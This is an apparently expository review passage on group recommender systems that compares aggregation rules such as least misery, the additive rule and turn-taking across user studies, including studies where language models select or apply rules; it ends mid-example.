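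One possible reason is that choosing and judging draw attention to different things. A student who has already chosen five clips compares the ones that are left, and G looks safe because nobody rates it below 5. A judge sees the whole sequence and notices what is missing. People may also avoid a rule because it is too complex to work out, as Masthoff points out. The two students whose lists matched the product rule showed no sign of having multiplied the ratings.

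The difference could also come from the participants, since students did the choosing and staff did the judging. Both experiments used a single table of ratings, invented viewers and small samples of mostly computing students or university staff. The product rule's lead might disappear with other ratings or a larger group.

The participants did not watch any clips, either. In a third experiment, students rated their interest in seven news items, then rated them again after imagining that the news had opened with a deadly fire at their own university. Average interest fell for all seven items. For an earthquake in Bulgaria, it fell from 5.5 to 4.0. If one item can change the other ratings this much, a sequence that looks balanced in a table may not feel balanced to viewers. Masthoff recommends recalculating the ratings after each item.

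### Choosing with money or rankings

Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021), in *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting*, gave a similar task to 60 Israeli and 40 Polish students. Each student played the manager of a small shopping mall with five stores and had a grant of 10 million shekels to spend on projects such as a lift or more parking. The students knew how much each project would raise each store's revenue, and chose between five packages of projects. One package maximised the stores' total gain, one the product of their gains, and one the lowest gain. The other two came from recent methods for letting residents vote on a public budget.

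Rosenfeld and Talmon found that some recent methods differ greatly from what people expect, while some more standard approaches match it better.

Adding is easier to defend here than in the choice of a film, because revenues in shekels can be compared directly across stores and a mall manager has an obvious interest in the total. Rosenfeld and Talmon deliberately left the word "fair" out of the scenario, and they found signs that what people consider desirable can differ from what they consider fair.

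People also look for compromise when they have no ratings. Ambühl and Bernheim (2024), in *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, studied people who choose for a group they don't belong to and know only how its members rank the options. *The Will of the People*, an early abstract of the study, describes two such choices: assigning tasks to workers and donating money to a political party. According to *Interpreting the Will of the People*, a later version, few people followed the majority, and rules that promote compromise were common. Participants used the rankings to guess how strongly members felt about the options, and compared how much each member would be giving up.

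### Real groups choose a destination

In all these studies, people chose for others, whereas *Observing Group Decision Making Processes* (Delic, Neidhardt and colleagues, 2016) studied groups choosing for themselves. Seventy-eight students in 24 groups first gave their own opinions of ten European cities. Each group of two to four then met to discuss an imaginary trip together and agreed on a first and second choice of city. The researchers then checked how well five rules predicted each group's first choice from its members' earlier opinions.

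| Rule | Precision for the first choice |
|---|---|
| Product | 0.343 |
| Additive utilitarian | 0.333 |
| Median | 0.277 |
| Least misery | 0.200 |
| Most pleasure | 0.140 |

A random guess would be right one time in ten, so most pleasure did little better than chance. Ties may partly explain this. If four people each give the top rating to a different favourite, most pleasure scores all four options equally. The product and the sum did best, but they differed by less than one group in 24, and both were wrong about two times in three.

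Some groups started by ruling out cities that anyone disliked, and groups whose members had very different tastes often took a vote. One group gave 10, 5 and 3 points to each member's top three cities and let each member take 5 points away from one city. None of the five rules combines a sum with a limited veto in this way.

The study later grew to 200 people. *Observing User Behavior in Group Recommender Systems*, which reports 60 groups, compared three rules on this larger dataset. Two of its measures are prediction errors, where lower is better, and two are ranking scores, where higher is better.

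| | Typical error | Error for the worst group | Ranking score (NDCG) | Ranking score (MAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.041 | **1.814** | 0.676 | **0.218** |
| Least misery | **0.919** | 2.170 | **0.682** | 0.209 |
| Most pleasure | 1.766 | 2.518 | **0.682** | **0.218** |

According to the abstract, each rule wins twice and none is convincing. But both wins for most pleasure are ties, and its typical error is far larger than the others'. The errors are hard to interpret, though, because the groups named two cities without rating any, and the abstract doesn't explain how a group's rating was calculated.

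Emamgholizadeh and colleagues count 55 groups in the same data and added 24 from a second round with more varied destinations. Across all 79 groups, the average was the best of the simple rules at predicting the group's choice, and most pleasure was consistently the worst. Most of these groups come from the same data, so this isn't independent confirmation. The researchers also squared every rating before averaging, as the designers of MusicFX did, which gives high ratings more influence than in the usual average.

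Predicting a group's choice is difficult for people too. Emamgholizadeh and colleagues showed ten people the members' ratings for all 79 groups and asked them to guess what each group had chosen. Their guesses were right 37% of the time on average, and the best person was right 46% of the time. A statistical model trained on other groups' choices was right almost half the time.

Groups may behave differently when the options form a natural scale. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2018), in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, let groups talk freely before deciding how to repay a gift or which lottery to choose. In both cases, the median member significantly influenced the decision. A group can settle on a middle amount of money but not on a middle city between Lisbon and Stockholm, which may be why the median did worse than the sum in the tourism study.

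A rule may also fail to predict a group's choice but still recommend a city that its members would like. In the first 24 groups, 40 of the 78 people didn't get their favourite city, but 27 of those 40 were still excited about the group's choice, compared with 35 of the 38 who did get their favourite. About half of all the individual ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so many groups could probably have been happy with several of the cities.

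## How people judge the recommendations each rule produces

In Masthoff's second experiment, only seven or eight people judged each sequence of clips. In later surveys, hundreds of people judged whether each restaurant recommendation was fair, whether the group would agree on it and whether the members would be satisfied. Two of these surveys used the same small table of ratings from 1 to 5 but had opposite results for least misery.

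| Restaurant | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo | Sum | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Least misery |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | Additive utilitarian, approval voting, majority voting |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Most pleasure |

Approval voting here counted only ratings of 4 or 5 as approvals. Majority voting scores each restaurant by its most common rating.

A and B are very close. B's sum is one point higher, A's lowest rating is one point higher, and the product of the ratings is 64 for both. Choosing by least misery instead of the sum therefore lowers this group's total by one point, compared with nine in the restaurant example.

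### Two verdicts on least misery

The first survey, in *Towards Social Choice-based Explanations in Group Recommender Systems* (Tran, Atas and colleagues, 2019), examined which explanations make a recommendation more acceptable. It found that the best ones referred to the preferences of all members or of the majority. *Social Choice-based Explanations*, a longer paper by Tran, Atas and colleagues that appears to cover the same study, reports that the participants were 135 staff and students at universities in Austria and Vietnam. Each read six explanations in random order, one for each of the five rules in the table and one for turn-taking, and rated them on a five-point scale.

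The simplest explanations only described the rule. For the sum, it was that the restaurant "achieves the highest total rating". About 45 people rated each of these. Tran and colleagues compared the explanations by mean rank. They ranked all the answers to a question from lowest to highest, then averaged the ranks for each explanation. An average explanation would have a mean rank of about 117.

| Rule explained | Fairness | Consensus | Satisfaction |
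|---|---|---|---|
| Additive utilitarian | 143.6 | 143.5 | 132.2 |
| Approval voting | 136.2 | 125.9 | 130.8 |
| Majority voting | 131.5 | 131.8 | 132.5 |
| Least misery | 114.9 | 118.7 | 117.7 |
| Most pleasure | 57.2 | 63.5 | 70.1 |

Least misery ranks below the sum and approval voting on all three questions but is close to the average. Most pleasure is far below all the others. Tran and colleagues attribute the significant differences to most pleasure and, in another set of explanations, to turn-taking. They report no test result comparing least misery with the sum or approval voting, so its lower rank may be due to chance.

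In 2021, Barile, Najafian and colleagues repeated the study with changes (*Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations*). They recruited 400 people online and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each of the remaining 399 saw the table and one rule's recommendation, and answered on a seven-point scale. A third got no explanation, a third a short one and a third a detailed one.

Most pleasure again came last on all three questions, and it differed significantly from every other rule (p < 0.001). The choice of rule accounted for roughly 27% of the variation in answers about fairness, 29% for consensus and 34% for satisfaction. Least misery did better than before. Participants judged it significantly fairer than approval voting (p = 0.004) and majority voting (p = 0.005), but not significantly fairer than the sum. On consensus and satisfaction, it scored significantly higher only than most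 pleasure.

The sum, approval voting and majority voting all recommended Restaurant B, so people who saw no explanation got the same page under all three. Any real difference between these rules could come only from the wording of the explanations. The finding that least misery is fairer than approval voting therefore means that people in this study thought Restaurant A, which least misery recommended, was somewhat fairer than B. It provides no evidence about groups for which approval voting and the sum would choose differently.

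### How the questions may have changed the answers

Barile and colleagues suggest two reasons for the different results. The first is that Tran and colleagues' participants saw several rules. Three of the six explanations in that study recommended Restaurant B, which three of the four friends rate 4. Someone who has just read the case for B may be less impressed by A, which only two friends like. Barile and colleagues' participants could also see B's ratings in the table, but those who judged A had not read an argument for B.

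The second is that the two surveys asked about different things. Tran and colleagues asked whether the explanation "convinces you" that the recommendation is fair, while Barile and colleagues asked about the recommendation itself. This could matter a lot for least misery, whose explanation was that no member "has a real problem" with the restaurant, even though Alex and Anna both rate A only 2 out of 5. A reader could find that explanation unconvincing and still think A is a fair choice.

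A small difference in wording could also favour least misery. Tran and colleagues asked whether the recommendation was fair "to group members", while Barile and colleagues asked whether it was fair "to all group members". B suits most of the group, but Alex rates it 1, so the word "all" may have drawn attention to Alex.

The surveys also differed in their participants and in the length of their answer scales. We can't tell which of these differences mattered, if any, because the evidence for a reversal is weak. Least misery did worse than the sum in one survey and better in the other, but neither result was shown to be significant. With two restaurants this evenly matched, a small shift in emphasis could easily change the result.

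The low score for most pleasure is much better supported because it appeared under both designs. But it also comes from a single restaurant, which three of the four people rate 1. Barile and colleagues acknowledge that the result might have been different if the rule's choice had displeased fewer members.

### Four kinds of group

The four friends are an example of a minority group, in which one member's tastes differ from everyone else's. To test whether the pattern of agreement matters, the same team ran a second study with five members, ten restaurants and four group configurations. Besides the minority group, these were the uniform group, in which all members have similar tastes, the divergent group, in which no two do, and the coalitional group, which has two camps.

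The researchers generated random ratings from 1 to 5 until they had a group that fitted each description. They measured how similar two members were by the distance between their ratings, which works out as:

similarity = 1 − d/4

Here d is the root-mean-square difference between two members' ratings, which is the square root of the average squared difference across restaurants. Two members counted as similar if their similarity was at least 0.539 (d of at most 1.84 points) and as dissimilar if it was at most 0.408 (d of at least 2.37 points). Ratings in the "uniform" group could therefore still differ substantially. For example, Alex rates Restaurant 4 a 5 and David rates it 2.

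After excluding people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes, the researchers had 288 participants, 48 for each of six rules. The rules were the five from the first study plus turn-taking. Each person judged one rule's recommendation for all four groups, in random order, and half the participants saw a short explanation.

The table shows F-statistics, which compare the differences between conditions with the variation among people's answers. Chance alone would produce a value near 1.

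| | Fairness | Consensus | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 6.36 | 8.39 | 8.75 |
| Group configuration | 67.18 | 62.89 | 67.42 |
| Rule and configuration together | 20.11 | 20.48 | 24.64 |
| Explanation | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The first three rows are all significant at p < 0.001. Taking all six rules together, people gave lower scores to recommendations for the divergent and minority groups than for the other two. The third row is an interaction, which means that the differences between rules changed from one group to another. (The published text once describes this as an interaction between rules and "explanation types", but the statistics are those for rules and group configurations. Rules and explanations had no significant interaction.)

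Averaged over the four groups, people judged approval voting less fair than the sum, majority voting and turn-taking. Most pleasure was less fair than the sum and turn-taking, and least misery less fair than turn-taking. Least misery also did worse than the sum on consensus and satisfaction. The results for each configuration were:

- Minority: most pleasure did significantly worse than the other rules. The sum looked best, but its lead over the remaining rules was not significant.
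- Divergent: the sum did best. People found it fairer than least misery, likelier to bring agreement than least misery, approval voting or majority voting, and more satisfying than every other rule.
- Coalitional: turn-taking and majority voting did best on all three questions, followed by least misery.
- Uniform: turn-taking and most pleasure did best.

Based on these results, the researchers recommend avoiding most pleasure for minority groups but preferring it for uniform ones, using turn-taking for uniform and coalitional groups, and the sum when the configuration is unclear.

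### Why the fourth choice matters

Participants judged each rule's fourth choice of restaurant, after reading that the group had already been to the first three and couldn't go back yet. This let the researchers include turn-taking, which makes little sense for a single dinner. But it also means that a rule that recommended the best restaurants early had a worse one left for its fourth choice.

The researchers published the ratings and each rule's full list, so we can see what people were judging. The table shows the five members' ratings of each rule's fourth choice, with the sum in brackets.

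| Rule | Uniform | Divergent | Coalitional | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive utilitarian | 2, 5, 5, 2, 3 (17) | 3, 3, 1, 5, 4 (16) | 2, 4, 5, 4, 1 (16) | 3, 4, 5, 5, 1 (18) |
| Approval voting | 5, 4, 2, 2, 3 (16) | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 (17) | 1, 4, 4, 4, 2 (15) | 5, 5, 3, 5, 1 (19) |
| Least misery | 5, 4, 2, 2, 3 (16) | 2, 4, 5, 1, 4 (16) | 2, 3, 5, 3, 3 (16) | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 (13) |
| Most pleasure | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 (23) | 2, 5, 1, 4, 5 (17) | 2, 3, 5, 3, 3 (16) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 (9) |
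| Majority voting | 2, 5, 5, 2, 3 (17) | 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 (15) | 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 (21) | 3, 5, 4, 4, 2 (18) |
| Turn-taking | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 (23) | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 (17) | 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 (21) | 3, 4, 5, 5, 1 (18) |

In the uniform group, most pleasure and turn-taking recommended Restaurant 6, which every member rates 4 or 5. The sum, least misery, approval voting and majority voting had already recommended it for the second dinner, so only weaker restaurants were left by the fourth.

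Restaurant 6 was still available under most pleasure because the study listed tied restaurants in numerical order. Five restaurants in the uniform group have a top rating of 5, so they were listed as 2, 4, 5, 6, 8. If the researchers had broken the ties by leximax or by the sum, the fourth choice under most pleasure would have been Restaurant 8, as it was under the sum.

Numerical order also explains the rule's failure in the minority group. Eight of the ten restaurants there have a 5 from somebody, and the fourth of these in numerical order is Restaurant 6. Pat rates it 5 and everyone else rates it 1, giving it the lowest sum in the table. Leximax would have put it last of the eight and made Restaurant 7, which every member rates at least 3, the fourth choice.

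The advice to use most pleasure for uniform groups and avoid it for minority groups depends heavily on how the restaurants were numbered, because a different numbering would have changed which restaurants most pleasure recommended to both groups in the study. The advice may still be good, since a like-minded group has less to lose from following one enthusiast, and a real system that breaks ties arbitrarily could make the same bad choice for a minority group.

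Least misery also produced ties. In the divergent group, every restaurant has at least one rating of 1, so all ten tie and the rule lists them in numerical order. People who judged the sum fairer than least misery for this group were therefore comparing it with an arbitrary order. In the minority group, least misery recommended Restaurant 5 although Restaurant 8, which dominates it, was still available. Leximin would have chosen Restaurant 8.

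These ties were hard to avoid because the researchers gave every member two or three 5s and two or three 1s among only ten restaurants. As a result, 38 of the 40 restaurants in the four groups got a 5 or a 1 from at least one member.

### A good dinner or a good plan

Turn-taking and majority voting did best in the coalitional group. The researchers suggest that a rule used several times can satisfy each camp roughly equally. A simpler explanation, based on the ratings, is that both rules recommended Restaurant 2, which every member rates 4 or 5, while the other four rules had already used it.

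If we add up each member's ratings over all four dinners, the order of the rules changes.

| Rule, coalitional group | Total | Lowest member | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least misery | 78 | 14 | 3 |
| Additive utilitarian | 78 | 12 | 6 |
| Most pleasure | 75 | 11 | 8 |
| Approval voting | 74 | 10 | 8 |
| Turn-taking | 72 | 13 | 3 |
| Majority voting | 70 | 11 | 8 |

Majority voting has the lowest total and does worse than the sum on all three measures. Its second and third choices were restaurants that Terry and Vic both rate 1. Turn-taking is easier to defend because it divides a low total quite evenly. Least misery ties with the sum for the highest total and with turn-taking for the smallest gap, and it has the highest result for the worst-off member. A group planning four dinners would have good reason to prefer least misery, but people who judged only the fourth dinner ranked it third.

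Past dinners may still have influenced the answers, since participants could see where the group had been. Least misery and most pleasure recommended the same restaurant to the coalitional group, but people gave least misery's recommendation higher scores. One possible reason is that its earlier choices had suited Robin and Willie, the smaller camp, better. Willie had rated those three dinners 4, 3 and 4, and would have rated the three chosen by most pleasure 1, 4 and 3. Chance or the wording of the explanations could also account for the difference.

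The divergent group is the most informative about what people value. The additive rule did best there, even though its fourth choice had a lower total than the fourth choices of three other rules. That choice scored 16 points, while the restaurant that approval voting and turn-taking recommended scored 17 but would delight three members and make two miserable. People expected the 16-point restaurant to satisfy the group more. Four of its five ratings are 3 or higher, while the other rules' fourth choices have only three such ratings. People may have looked at how many members would find the restaurant acceptable, or they may have noticed that Hilary, who rates it 1, had rated two of the last three dinners 5. Either way, its total does not explain why people preferred it.

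The study had 288 participants but only one group of each kind, so these results estimate quite precisely how people judge four particular tables of ratings. To learn about minority groups in general, researchers would have to show people many such groups.

### Judging from outside the group

In all these surveys, participants judged dinners that other people would eat. Barile and colleagues point out that an outsider may be less biased than a group member, and that members' judgements of fairness probably depend on whether the recommendation favours them. For example, Alex might well think Restaurant C is a fair choice, especially after several dinners that suited the others.

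A survey that asks members how satisfied they would be and averages their answers applies the additive rule. If the four friends' answers match their ratings, the averages are 3 for A, 3.25 for B and 2 for C, which is the same order that the sum gives. A question about fairness could give a different order, but only if members can set their own ratings aside when they answer it.

Outsiders may also overestimate how much members mind not getting their preferred option. They see a rating of 2 in a table and imagine a bad evening, while the person who gave it may enjoy the company anyway. In the study of student groups choosing a destination, most of those who didn't get their favourite city were still excited about the group's choice. However, those students had talked it over together, and a member who gets a disappointing recommendation from a system without any discussion might be less forgiving.

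The surveys used unnamed restaurants, which probably made it easier for respondents to be detached, since they didn't have to picture a particular dish or price. Choosing a restaurant is also a fairly minor decision, and people might care more about a low rating for a week's holiday.

### Explanations that add nothing to the table

Explanations of the rule had no measurable effect on people's judgements in either of the Barile team's studies. In the first, the F-statistics for explanation were 0.35 for fairness, 0.14 for consensus and 0.15 for satisfaction. The detailed explanation showed the arithmetic, for example that B's ratings add up to 13, but did no better than the short explanation or no explanation. The second study had larger groups and more restaurants, which the researchers had expected to make explanations more useful, but they again had no measurable effect.

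This is less surprising given that participants had all the ratings in front of them. A sentence about the highest total explained how the system had reached its choice but added no information about whether Alex would enjoy the dinner. In a real system, members may not see each other's ratings, so they would learn more from the same sentence.

Tran and colleagues also tested explanations that added information. One version mentioned that the recommendation supported someone who had lost out in recent decisions. For most pleasure, this raised the mean rank for fairness from 40.8 to 54.2 in a comparison of just the two versions (p = 0.013). The increase makes sense because restaurant C seems to favor Alex over everyone else, and Alex's earlier disappointments give the others a reason to accept it.

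The same information didn't make any other rule seem fairer, and it lowered the consensus score for the additive utilitarian rule. Promising the losers priority next time didn't significantly change the fairness or consensus scores for any rule. People seem to have given more weight to past disappointments than to promises.

Turn-taking also did badly in this survey when its explanation said that the other members would get their turns later. Participants found it significantly less fair than the sum, approval voting, majority voting and least misery. In the later study of four groups, where three turns had already passed, it was among the best rules. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that timing caused the change, but an outsider has more reason to trust turn-taking after seeing some of the turns.

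### Which rules people understand

An explanation might still help people understand a rule even if it doesn't change their opinion of the result. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues tested this in a 2025 trial with 271 people. Each participant saw recommendations from the sum, least misery or approval voting, with no explanation, a short text, or the text and a bar chart, which made nine conditions of about 30 people each. All the groups were minority groups, and this time the researchers excluded any with a tie at the fourth choice.

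Participants first practised on six groups. For each group, they guessed the recommendation, saw the real one and then gave a final answer. They then answered six test questions: two on which restaurant the system would recommend to a new group, two on what change would lead to a different recommendation, and two on whether a given recommendation was correct. They also rated their own understanding of the system.

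On average, participants answered 72% of the questions correctly and rated their own understanding 5.51 out of 7. The table shows the share of correct answers for each kind of explanation.

| | Predict the choice | Change the choice | Spot an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 52% | 82% |
| Text | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Text and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

The text group did best on all three tasks, but neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to the overall score (p = 0.23) or to how well people thought they understood (p = 0.10). The tasks also differed in difficulty. Someone guessing would spot half the errors, since that task had only two possible answers, while the other questions had at least four. People took nearly two minutes on average to find a change that would alter the recommendation, probably because they had to work through the rule several times.

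The rule itself affected both test scores (F = 4.08, p = 0.018) and people's ratings of their own understanding (F = 6.35, p = 0.002). Compared with people who saw approval voting, those who saw least misery scored higher on the test (p = 0.024), and those who saw the sum rated their understanding higher (p = 0.001). The other differences between rules were not significant. Waterschoot and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons as tests of their hypotheses, so another study should check them.

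Approval voting may be harder to follow because of its threshold. It counted only ratings above 3, and people without an explanation had to work this out from examples. But the threshold may not be the whole problem, because the text explanation states it, and the study found no sign that the text helped more with approval voting than with the other rules. People may also find it hard to ignore the difference between a 4 and a 5 when they can see both.

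Waterschoot and colleagues think participants may have stopped looking for information once they had enough to answer reasonably well. People who saw only the ratings and past choices, without an explanation, scored about the same as everyone else. But in all three explanation groups, people rated their understanding lower after the test than before it.

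## Choosing the rule to suit the group, by formula or by language model

In the surveys, the rule that people liked best depended on the pattern of tastes in the group, so a system could use different rules for different groups. Researchers have tried choosing the rule with a formula that measures how close the members are, and with a language model that predicts how people would judge each rule's recommendation.

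### Close friends, acquaintances and strangers

In *Enhancing Group Recommendation by Incorporating Social Relationship Interactions* (2010), Gartrell, Xing and colleagues proposed most pleasure for close groups, the average for groups with moderate ties and least misery for groups with weak ties. They reasoned that strangers will politely avoid anything that somebody dislikes. Our five diners would go to W if they were close friends, to Z if they were acquaintances and to X if they had just met.

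The formula measures closeness by sorting each pair of members into one of five levels, based on how often they are in contact, and averaging over all pairs. It uses most pleasure if the average is above 0.67 and least misery if it is below 0.33. The levels run from 1 to 5, so the researchers must have rescaled them first. The formula also adds a bonus for items that members agree on and multiplies each rating by the member's share of the group's expertise.

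Under least misery, the expertise weights have the odd effect of making less expert members more likely to set the group's score. Suppose an expert with a weight of 0.75 rates a film 2 and a novice with a weight of 0.25 rates it 4. The weighted ratings are 1.5 and 1, so the novice's rating sets the score, although it is the expert who dislikes the film.

The evidence came from 32 students in ten groups: four couples, two trios of close friends, three pairs of acquaintances and one group of twelve people who had just met. They watched trailers for 20 films, rated them alone, then discussed them and agreed on a group rating for each. To link closeness to the rules, Gartrell and colleagues picked three of the ten groups and correlated each rule's scores with the group's agreed ratings.

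| | Most pleasure | Average | Least misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One couple | **0.83** | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| One pair of acquaintances | 0.84 | **0.93** | 0.87 |
| Twelve new acquaintances | 0.18 | 0.59 | **0.95** |

Each row is a single group. With only 20 films, the couple's preference for most pleasure over the average could easily be chance. The group with the weakest ties was also by far the largest. Almost every film pleases at least one of twelve people, so the highest rating hardly varies and can't predict much. The low figure for most pleasure in the last row may therefore reflect the group's size rather than its members' politeness.

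Across all ten groups, the full formula's typical error in predicting a group's rating was about 0.58 points. The older method of subtracting a penalty for disagreement had an error of at least 0.87. But Gartrell and colleagues had chosen the weights for ratings and agreement after looking at the same data.

### Five hundred restaurant outings

Several of the same researchers later tried the idea on a larger scale. In *GEVR*, Zhang, Gartrell and colleagues (2019) studied 502 restaurant outings that groups of three to six people had planned with a phone app. They estimated closeness mainly from how often two members' phones had been within 20 metres of each other for at least five minutes, and then predicted which part of town would win the group's vote.

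Switching between the three rules gave the right answer 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the average, 76.0% for most pleasure and 68.9% for least misery. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the two closeness thresholds, now 0.2 and 0.6, because they worked best on these same outings. Thresholds tuned this way can always at least match the average on the same data, because one setting applies the average to every group. Some of the 5.5-point lead over the average probably comes from this tuning.

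The test also measured where groups went, not how much they enjoyed it. If one friend talks the others into going to a favourite restaurant, the most pleasure rule predicts the choice correctly even if the others don't enjoy the evening.

Barile, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*, mention both papers but describe the basis for the scheme as "anecdotal observations on limited numbers of groups", and know of no study that validates it. Validation would be difficult because any rule that a system reserves for close friends will tend to look successful. Delic, Masthoff and colleagues (2018), in *How to Use Social Relationships in Group Recommenders*, studied 150 people in 41 groups choosing a travel destination, and found that close groups were significantly happier with their decisions than loosely connected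 ones. A fair test would have to use most pleasure for some close groups and the average for others.

### A model trained on survey answers

Barile and colleagues' advice on which rule to use depends on the group configuration, which, unlike closeness, appears in a table of ratings. *Consensus vs. Dissent*, from July 2026, describes a system that learns from the same survey answers but evaluates each group separately instead of sorting it into a type.

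The system takes a group's ratings and works out what six rules would recommend: the four standard ones, majority voting and turn-taking. For each recommendation, a language model plays the part of five survey participants, scoring fairness, consensus and satisfaction as each one. The system averages each recommendation's scores and shows the group the recommendation with the highest average. The 30 assessments per group can take several minutes on some hardware.

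Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, using judgements from the survey of the four group configurations. They set aside 262 of the 1,152 judgements for testing. For the other 890, they had a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write short reasons that fitted the participant's score, often in several versions. This produced 5,318 training examples.

That survey used only four tables of ratings, so the extra reasons add variety in wording but no new groups. The judgements held back for testing came from the same four tables, so they couldn't show whether the model had learned anything that applies elsewhere.

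The researchers then tried the models on 1,180 new groups. They compared the distribution of the models' scores with that of the human answers, using a distance that is 0 when the two match. For satisfaction, training reduced OLMo's distance from 1.16 to 0.68. But this distance doesn't show whether the model gives high scores to the recommendations that people like, because a program that ignored the ratings and drew scores at random from the human answers would get a distance close to 0.

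### What 284 people thought of its choices

A better test is to ask people about the recommendations. The researchers created 16 groups, four of each configuration, and recruited 284 participants. About 40 people judged each of the six rules and another 40 judged the system's picks. Each person saw one group of each configuration. The table shows the average answers on a scale from −3 to 3.

| | Fairness | Consensus | Satisfaction |
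|---|---|---|---|
| System's pick | **0.82** | **0.81** | 0.68 |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.74 | **0.70** |
| Additive utilitarian | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Majority voting | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The system scored highest on fairness and consensus, and just below turn-taking on satisfaction. (According to the paper's abstract, however, it scored highest on satisfaction and consensus.) It beat the additive rule by 0.31 points on fairness, but by only 0.10 on satisfaction and 0.05 on consensus.

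Because they tested three questions, the researchers required a p-value below 0.017. By that standard, the choice among the seven options had a significant overall effect on consensus (p = 0.012), but not on fairness (p = 0.068) or satisfaction (p = 0.032). The group configuration had a far larger effect on all three. The differences between the seven options also varied significantly with the configuration, as in the earlier survey.

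In follow-up comparisons, the system's advantages were mainly in coalitional groups, where it beat approval voting on all three questions and the additive rule on fairness and consensus. In minority groups, it beat majority voting on consensus and satisfaction, and most pleasure on satisfaction. Across all groups, people found it fairer than majority voting and more likely to bring agreement than most pleasure. The paper reports no significant lead over turn-taking or least misery. There were 90 possible comparisons (six rules and three questions, with results overall and for each of four configurations), so one or two of these differences could be due to chance.

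The system chose the additive rule for six of the 16 groups and turn-taking for four, the two rules that also did best when used for every group. It chose most pleasure twice, both times for uniform groups, and picked a different rule for each of the four coalitional groups. Much of this follows the earlier advice for each configuration. A short lookup table of that advice might have done as well, but the study didn't include one.

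### Six different pasts

As in the earlier survey, participants judged each rule's fourth choice, after three imaginary dinners. This gives the system an advantage no real system would have, because each rule has its own three earlier dinners and the system can choose whichever rule still has a good restaurant left. It can do this even if that rule has a low total over all four dinners, as majority voting did in the earlier survey's coalitional group.

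A real group has only one past, and if it had used the system from the start, the system would have recommended the best restaurants early, like any other rule applied to one dinner at a time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model can recognise a good dinner than that switching rules serves a group well over time. Testing the second claim would require participants to judge a series of dinners, all chosen by the system.

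### When nobody names a rule

People can also paste their ratings into a general-purpose language model and ask for a recommendation without mentioning any rule. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot and colleagues did this with four models small enough to run on a local computer. They invented 1,500 groups of four people with random ratings from 0 to 100, and asked each model for a top ten and an explanation. The table shows how closely the models' top tens from 50 items matched each rule's list, with 1 being a perfect match.

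| | Additive utilitarian | Most pleasure | Least misery | Approval voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | **0.81** | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Mistral NeMo | **0.78** | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.82 | **0.84** | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Phi 4 | **0.84** | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Random list | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Three of the four models came closest to the additive rule, and Gemma came closest to most pleasure. A close match doesn't prove that a model followed the rule, because the rules produce overlapping lists. An item with a high total, for example, often has a high top rating too. The results differed little between groups with similar tastes and groups with divergent tastes, so the models showed no sign of adapting the rule to the group.

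The explanations were a poor guide to what the models had done. With 50 items, 84% of Gemma's explanations mentioned averaging, although its lists looked more like most pleasure. With 25 items, 76% of Llama's cited popularity without defining it, for example by calling the items "well-liked by the group". With 75 items, 64% of Mistral's described the list as diverse, although the items had no names or descriptions and the model therefore had almost no basis for judging diversity. A group that reads such an explanation can't tell whose preferences decided the result.

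### Carrying out a named rule

Naming the rule should remove the doubt if the model applies it correctly. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot and colleagues gave four small models 1,000 invented groups of two, four or eight people with 5 to 50 items, and described one of the four rules each time. Phi 4 found a correct winner for 83% of the groups, Mistral for 73%, and Llama and Gemma for 56% each.

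The models' average accuracy was 82% for most pleasure, 69% for approval voting, 62% for the additive rule and 58% for least misery. The lead for most pleasure may be partly due to its many ties in large groups. The researchers accepted any of the tied winners, so a model could often be right by guessing.

Phi 4 was almost always right with up to 80 ratings, but its accuracy fell steeply beyond that. The table shows its results for groups choosing among 50 items.

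| Ratings | Listed by item | Listed by person | By item, with three worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% | 93% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% | 92% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% | 71% |

Every rule scores one item at a time, so a language model that reads the ratings person by person has to gather each item's ratings from different places. Worked examples helped the model far more than any other change tested. Asking it for an explanation or replacing the anonymous items with film titles made little difference.

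These were small models, and stronger ones make fewer such mistakes. But a few lines of code apply any of the four rules to any number of ratings without error, so a system that uses a language model to talk to the group can still do the arithmetic that way.

### Two people who can't both be happy

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested three much stronger models in August 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. When told which rule to use, they made no mistakes in 1,500 trials. Each trial had only ten ratings, from two people choosing among five options. The study mainly examined who decides on the rule.

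In the cases that matter most, the additive rule and least misery pick different options. Here is one of them, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

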